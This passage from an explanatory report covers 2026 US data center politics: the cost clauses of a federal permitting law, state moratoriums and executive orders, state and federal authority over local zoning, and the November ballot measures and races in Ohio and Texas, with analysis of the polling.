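- **Who must pay.** The clauses cover AI data centers, software-service facilities and cryptocurrency mines. These customers must bear all the transmission costs that regulators or utilities assign to them.
- **Guarantees before construction.** A utility must get a financial guarantee or other funding from the operator before it builds or upgrades anything for a covered facility. This protects other customers if the data center never opens.
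- **Costs after leaving.** An operator that ends its contract or stops buying power may still owe its assigned grid costs. Otherwise, a company could close after five years and leave households paying for a power line that lasts forty.
- **Protection for other customers.** Households and other businesses can't be charged additional retail electricity costs tied to these facilities.
- **Federal rules.** The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has 90 days to propose rules on sharing the costs, which gives it until early March 2027.

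The protection for other customers may not cover the increase in PJM capacity prices caused by data centers. Nobody assigns that increase to households, so FERC will have to decide whether it counts as a cost "tied to" the data centers. If it doesn't, households will keep paying it.

The law also creates a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which offers local governments technical advice. This could help small planning offices that have never dealt with a project needing a gigawatt of electricity, but it wouldn't give them any new authority to reject one.

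The law split groups that are often allies. Renewable energy companies supported it because wind and solar farms depend on long transmission lines that are hard to get approved. Most environmental groups opposed it because it also helps gas pipelines and gas-fired plants. Abigail Dillen, the president of Earthjustice Action, complained that it "fast-tracks all kinds of projects that should never be built". Blum reports that industry and labor groups welcomed it.

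In Virginia, the signing raised concerns about further data center growth and higher utility costs among Loudoun County officials and Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, according to *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The cost clauses should help with utility costs if FERC writes strong rules. Data center growth depends more on county and state governments, which still decide where data centers can go.

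### State moratoriums

Lawmakers in 14 states introduced bills in 2026 to pause data center construction, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*. A memo from the North Dakota Legislature cites a count of 15 states for the 2025–26 session. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York are known to have passed such a bill. The table shows what happened to the best-documented proposals.

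| State | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Bill to pause data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027 | Passed on April 14, vetoed on April 24; override failed |
| New York | Bill to pause state permits above 20 megawatts for one year | Passed on June 4; awaiting the governor's decision in early September |
| New York | Governor's order pausing data centers above 50 megawatts for up to a year | Signed on July 14 |
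| Oregon | Governor's pauses on new projects on state land and on state environmental permits | Imposed in the fall |
| Virginia | Bill to pause final local approvals until grid backlogs cleared or July 2028 | Defeated |
| Georgia | Two bills, including a statewide moratorium | Session ended without either becoming law |
| South Dakota | Moratorium bill | Tabled in committee |

Maine came closest to enacting a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill. She objected that it would disrupt jobs tied to work already underway, according to Reuters' *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Mills supported a temporary pause but wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a public policy research center in New York. A review of state legislation by the law firm McGuireWoods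 (2026) puts the redevelopment's value at $550 million.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul paused large data centers for one year by executive order, even though the legislature had already passed its own moratorium (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Both measures require the state to study data centers' effects during the pause. The order has a higher threshold, so a 30-megawatt data center could go ahead under it but not under the bill. The order is also easier to undo, because a governor can withdraw it without a vote. The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

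The pause affects a lot of potential construction. Large electricity users, including data centers, had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts of demand to New York's grid (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Trump called the pause a "terrible decision" that would send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*). Some projects probably will move elsewhere, although the companies may return when the pause ends.

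In September, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek paused unapproved data center requests on state land through July 2027, according to Megaw's *Oregon Pauses New Data Center Projects on State Land Through July 2027* (2026). She then asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the result a de facto moratorium, because a company that owns suitable land still can't build without the permits.

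A Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium in October, according to DCD, after the defeat of the earlier bill that McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* describes.

### Other state laws

States have been much more willing to regulate data centers than to stop them. By July 2026, legislators in 46 states had filed around 200 bills about data centers, and 16 states had enacted 30 laws, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs*. The main subjects were energy and water costs, tax incentives and moratoriums.

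Many of the bills would make developers cover their energy costs and report how much energy they use. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 27 states advancing such bills in the spring and said California, Ohio and Utah had already enacted them. Reporting requirements make it easier for residents and regulators to check a company's promises, though they don't reduce a data center's use of water or power.

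Some states are withdrawing financial support. After vetoing the moratorium, Mills signed a law that bars data centers from state business development programs. In New York, Hochul plans to reconsider tax incentives and make developers contribute to grid upgrades.

Pennsylvania set conditions on new data centers rather than pausing them. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order after a data center proposal stalled in the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development*). According to McGuireWoods, developers must pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental and transparency standards, and get local approval before the state will issue its permits.

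Republican Governor Greg Abbott of Texas froze several pending projects until they complete a required audit, TechRadar reports. Local governments have gone further than most states. More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers, according to a Heatmap count cited by TechRadar.

### Who can overrule whom

Cities and counties get their zoning powers from their state, so a state can limit those powers or override a local decision. Michigan's rule against exclusionary zoning gave the developer in Saline Township much of its leverage. In New York, a state office can override local rejections of renewable energy projects (Heatmap, *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency*, 2026). A state that wanted more data centers could create a similar office for them.

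A state can also block a data center that a town wants. The city of Umatilla, Oregon, has more than 20 data center projects in operation or development, about a fifth of the state's total. In October, five of its six council members voted to declare a state of emergency over Kotek's pause. City Manager Dave Stockdale said the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk. Oregon law allows emergency declarations over "financial loss", and the resolution authorized the city to seek a remedy in court. The city had healthy reserves, so the pause threatened future plans, such as a new police station, rather than current services.

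The federal government has much less control over most data center projects because they are on private land, where developers mainly need state and local permission. Trump's executive orders direct federal agencies and, according to MultiState, don't override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities.

The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress control of federal land, so a county generally can't use its zoning to keep a federally approved data center off a military base. The company may still need state environmental permits, a grid connection and water from a local utility. Building on federal land lets developers avoid some local objections if they can find a suitable site with enough power.

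Congress could override more local decisions. The Commerce Clause lets it regulate business between states, and the Supremacy Clause makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 used this authority for cell towers. Local governments still decide where towers go, but they can't effectively prohibit wireless service, and they must give written reasons for refusing a tower. A similar law for data centers could forbid outright bans while leaving local governments to set noise limits and choose sites. Congress could not order state officials to approve a project, because the Supreme Court has ruled that Congress may not make states carry out federal policy.

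Some supporters of construction think Trump can override state moratoriums without Congress. In *How Trump can fight data center bans*, Overcash (2026) argues that the president already has the legal tools to do so. Courts would probably be skeptical. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court said Congress must use exceedingly clear language to shift power over private land from the states to the federal government. A company could instead sue, arguing that a moratorium interferes with trade between states, but it would have a hard time winning if the state treats local and out-of-state companies alike.

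As of early December 2026, no federal law forces a state or town to accept a data center. Liu and colleagues report that the new permitting law limits states' ability to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate transmission lines, but leaves most permitting and zoning decisions alone. Opponents don't expect the law to stop them. "We still have the power to block many destructive projects," said Mariel Nanasi, who leads a group fighting an Oracle data center in New Mexico.

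State opposition may also grow before the federal law has much effect. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing or restricting construction. Some will face legislatures that disagree, but Hochul and Kotek have shown that governors can do a lot alone.

### Divisions within the parties

Democrats disagree about whether to stop construction or set conditions for it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium. Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer opposes any effort to block data centers, according to Kiowa County Press' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials*. Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse sponsored the permitting law. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for it, but most voted against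 it.

Even a mild bill can divide Democrats. The bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act would require state regulators to consider a federal standard on data centers' costs but let them reject it. Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, said Congress needed to do more, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Republicans may vote only for a weak bill, but passing one could make Congress less likely to return to the subject.

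Republicans are also divided, though fewer of them want to stop construction altogether. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, on a bill to protect consumers from rate increases caused by data centers (Axios, *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences*, 2026). Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, an early advocate of data centers, introduced a bill to make them cover added electricity and water costs.

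Some local Republicans defend their right to refuse data centers. Dawn Vogel, a Republican supervisor who backed a local moratorium, told TechRadar that the issue was "what's the best use for the land". That traditional conservative position conflicts with Trump's advice to communities. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, goes further and attacks AI as a threat to working people. Sanders makes the same charge from the left, Axios noted in its report on the Milltown Partners poll.

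The parties' positions may be unsettled partly because 49% of respondents in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll trusted neither party to handle AI. A politician in either party can therefore change sides without giving up an issue on which most voters trust that party. Hochul's order could make changing sides easier for other Democrats. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared this.

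Politicians could also try to win trust by making construction more acceptable instead of opposing it, as Shapiro, Hawley and Husted have done with rules on who pays. Trump has less freedom to change position because he has spent more than a year telling communities that data centers will make them rich.

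## How people voted in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, three weeks after the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and voted against the data centers in 40 of them. On the same day, Democrats who wanted restrictions won the governorship and a Senate seat in both Ohio and Texas. The local votes support the poll's finding that most people don't want a data center nearby, but it is much less clear whether the issue decided any of the statewide races.

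### The 41 ballot measures

A ballot measure puts a question directly to voters, and the result may bind the local government or only advise it. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) sorted the measures into categories for the election reference site Ballotpedia. The table uses slightly broader categories.

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
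| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban, often on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Permission for a site or project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Defeated |
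| Zoning, voter-approval or financial rules | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
| Review of large industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Voters in 18 Ohio communities decided 21 measures. Nine communities passed limits modeled on a proposed state constitutional amendment against data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury adopted a 25-megawatt limit, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). This limit still allows the small data centers that companies have run for decades, but it rules out the largest AI projects.

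Some Ohio voters overruled their officials. Wilmington's city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents collected enough signatures to force four referendums. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% still voted to overturn each rezoning. Piqua, a city of 20,000, banned data centers by two to one. Its voters also recalled the mayor and two other commissioners for approving a Meta data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts.

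All seven Illinois measures were advisory, so they don't stop any project by themselves. Wisconsin's measure, in Janesville, is binding. It now requires voters' approval for any project costing over $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus, according to Ballotpedia News (2026).

Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, which could have tilted some of these results, but data centers also lost when opposing them required a yes vote.

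The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where the proposal would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved any large industrial project. About 75% of the 430 people who voted rejected it. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, points out that the ballot language didn't mention data centers. People may have been voting on extra rules for large industrial projects in general, so the result doesn't show that Harwood wants a data center.

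### How the vote shares compare with the poll

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker that Lundry built, has the best collection of vote shares. Lundry counts both a yes to a ban and a no to a project as votes to restrict data centers. The tracker lists 47 measures, partly because it includes seven moratoriums in Maine where Bonatesta has three. The restricting side won 46 of the 47 measures.

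| Type of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial guarantee | 1 | 87% | Perry, Ohio: 87% |
| Advisory question | 10 | 81% | Morgan County, Illinois: 88% |
| Specific project | 6 | 79% | Wilmington and Ashville, Ohio: about 80% |
| Ban on any size | 4 | 78% | Alhambra, California: 83%, with votes still to count |
| Moratorium | 7 | 74% | |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% | |
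| Rules about procedure | 5 | 51% | Grove City, Ohio: 55%; Sprigg Township, Ohio: 53%; Harwood: about 25% |

The median of the 47 results was about 77%, and the share across all of the roughly 260,000 votes was 73%. A few close votes on procedure seem to explain the difference. The unweighted average of the results, which counts a village the same as a city, was also about 73%, so there's no sign that small places were more hostile than large ones.

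The 72% opposition in the October poll is close to these figures. It is closer still if people who took no side are left out, since an election counts only yes and no votes. If 4% of respondents had no view on a local data center, the same share as on the national question, then 75% of the rest opposed one.

The close match is partly luck, because the places that voted were not a random sample. Measures reach the ballot where opponents are organized. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, and a group that can collect enough signatures probably has many neighbors on its side. There was also a weaker selection effect in the other direction, because some very hostile places had no need for a vote after their officials had already acted. Ohio had 125 local moratoriums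 before the election, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*.

Voters may also be a few points more opposed to data centers than adults in general. Lundry reports that in the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. All four figures are 2 to 6 points higher than in the October poll. NBC News also found 76%, but the television networks have shared an exit poll in past elections, so the two results may come from the same interviews. The Associated Press's separate voter poll found about three-quarters opposed.

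Voting on a binding measure is also different from stating a preference. Someone can dislike data centers and still vote against a ban, perhaps because it would limit the town's options for years. Opposition to data centers averaged 10 points higher on advisory questions than on bans above a size limit, which fits this explanation. But different towns voted on each type, so the gap could also reflect differences in local opinion. The procedural measures show more clearly that people who oppose data centers don't automatically support every rule that might hinder one.

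Lundry concludes that opposition grows as the proposed location gets closer to home, and cites a Stockton University poll in New Jersey. Voters there split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. The 25-point gap between local and national opposition is much wider than the 6 points in the October poll, so the criticism that opponents want data centers built somewhere else may apply more to New Jersey than to the country as a whole.

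Rasmussen Reports' post-election figure is lower, at 57% opposed. Even among those who took a side, 62% were opposed, well below nearly every average in the table. The ballot results can't show that Rasmussen is wrong, because they come from places with organized opposition. The exit polls are a better check because they covered voters across the country, and they agree with the October poll.

### The races in Ohio and Texas

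Democrat Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race by about five points after making data centers central to his campaign. His ads called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Husted's bill to make data centers cover the costs they add did not rid him of that label. In an August memo, Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly called the issue an anchor around Husted's neck. Democrat Amy Acton won the governor's race.

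In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data center construction, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hinojosa promised a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott had himself told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data center permits. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wants to end the sales tax exemption on data center equipment.

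Georgia's new governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, also called for a pause in construction. Voters there could respond more directly to electricity bills because they elect the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 special elections, when bills and data centers were prominent issues. In November 2026 they won a third and took control for the first time since 1996.

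### How much the issue helped Democrats

Democrats did well almost everywhere, which makes it hard to credit any one issue. They won control of Congress and, by November 5, had gained a net 262 state legislative seats. Bonatesta reports that Republicans had not added seats in any chamber. Brown lost Ohio's other Senate seat by just under 4 points in 2024 and won by five this time, an improvement of about 9 points. Some of that improvement would surely have happened without data centers as an issue.

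Voters in NBC's exit poll could name as many factors in their vote for Congress as they liked, and most evidently named several. AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, which seems to show a large effect, but far more said the same about government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%).

A survey experiment by the polling company TrueDot.ai suggests that questions like NBC's produce exaggerated results. OpenAI paid for the survey, which randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves.

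- **The direct question.** One half had to say how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote. In this group, 57% answered "a lot" or "some".
- **The question with a filter.** The other half first had to say whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only people who said yes went on to say how much. In this group, 33% reported any influence.

Chance would account for only about 4 points of difference between two groups of that size, so the wording must explain most of the 24-point gap. People who hear "how much" tend to assume the answer is more than zero. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the lower figure, but the random split makes the experiment convincing.

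Even the 33% doesn't measure how many votes changed, since it includes Democrats who would have voted for their party regardless. But a small number of changed votes can decide a close race. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so data centers would have decided the Ohio Senate race if they moved 2.5% of voters from Husted to Brown. Nationally, 3% of TrueDot's respondents called data centers the most important issue in their vote. If Ohio was similar, that group could have decided the race, but only if most of its members would otherwise have voted Republican.

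Other evidence suggests that most Republicans didn't switch. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a local data center but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. CBS also says the opposition benefited Democrats because most opponents of data centers voted for them, but they could have done so even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. If Democrats and Republicans were each half of the electorate and everyone voted for their own party, with 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed, Democrats would receive 58% of opponents' votes.

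The same problem affects TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), in which four survey researchers use an August poll of 1,000 adults to suggest that Republicans' ties to the AI industry hurt them. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data center. The explanation is plausible, but an August poll cannot show why people voted as they did in November. A Hart Research survey for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That advantage would have helped Democrats only to the extent that people voted on the issue.

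Politico's October poll asked more directly about candidates. In January, supporting data center construction would have helped a candidate slightly, but by October it made people more likely to oppose the candidate. The answers are about hypothetical candidates who differ only on this issue, so they may not predict votes between real candidates who differ on many.

The best evidence against a large effect comes from advertising. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Campaign operatives from both parties had also told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. The Reason article argues that the issue mattered anyway, and that Democrats couldn't gain much from attacking data centers once Republicans had turned against them too. Candidates in difficult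 districts may also have been more likely to run these ads, in which case they would have done worse whatever their ads said.

A comparison between counties would help to separate the issue from the national mood. A researcher could calculate

effect = (change in the Democratic margin where companies had proposed data centers) − (change in similar counties without proposals)

A positive result would suggest that local fights affected how people voted. It could still miss much of data centers' effect on the election, because statewide advertising and higher electricity bills also reach counties where nobody has proposed a data center.

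Few candidates openly defended data centers, so there is little evidence of how voters respond to that position. Reason describes Trump as perhaps the only national politician to praise data centers, and he was not on the ballot. Abbott and Husted had both moved toward restrictions before they lost. Ruddock writes that Leading the Future, a political spending network whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put millions of dollars into races around the country with little success.

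The data center issue probably helped Democrats somewhat, most of all in Ohio, where Brown gave voters a reason to connect it with one candidate. Nothing so far shows that it decided that race or the Texas races. The local measures are much stronger evidence of what people think about data centers because each vote concerned a single question.

### How the industry and its critics responded

Ohio's largest business organization responded to the vote within a week with a report saying that data centers added more than $9 billion to the state's economy in 2025 (Kasler, 2026, *Voters pushed back on data centers*). That is roughly 1% of Ohio's economic output, but the figure doesn't show how much of the money reached residents of the towns that voted, and it is unlikely to reassure someone who expects a higher electricity bill.

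Lundry thinks voters were mainly angry about the cost of living, and that a data center is the one part of it they can vote against. TrueDot's survey gives this some support. Asked what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, compared with 15% for harm from AI and 13% for water use. Companies can respond to that worry by offering to protect people's bills. But 28% said the feeling that politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves. A discount can't fix the feeling of being ignored, especially if the company negotiates in secret.

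Some politicians read the result as a verdict on AI. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the revolt "just the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Ed Markey predicted many subpoenas for technology executives. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where Democrats ended long Republican control of the governorship, are all hubs of data center construction. Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026) reports that all three incoming governors promised moratoriums.

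Stanciuc reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity. The country would lose about 14% of its planned capacity if companies moved 70% of that capacity to other states, and about 32% if they could move only 30%.

In Texas, ending Hinojosa's moratorium would depend on the legislature. Democrats won the state House but not the Senate, so the two parties would have to agree on new laws. If they don't do so before the session ends in mid-2027, the pause could last much longer than Hinojosa's supporters or the companies expect. Two very large sites are already under construction, the 1,820-megawatt Stargate Frontier and the 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard, which is mostly for the AI company Anthropic. A halt to new approvals would affect them less than it would affect projects that still need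 permits.

In Ohio, the campaign group Conserve Ohio has asked lawmakers to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year. It also wants to put its 25-megawatt limit to a statewide vote in 2027, but *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reports that record turnout has made this harder. A petition to amend Ohio's constitution needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes in the last election for governor. The target was about 413,000 before November, and every additional 100,000 votes raised it by 10,000.

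In December, Clarksville, Arkansas, will decide whether to authorize bonds for two data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban. The Mandan vote should be a better measure of opinion in North Dakota than Harwood's was, because this time the question is about data centers.
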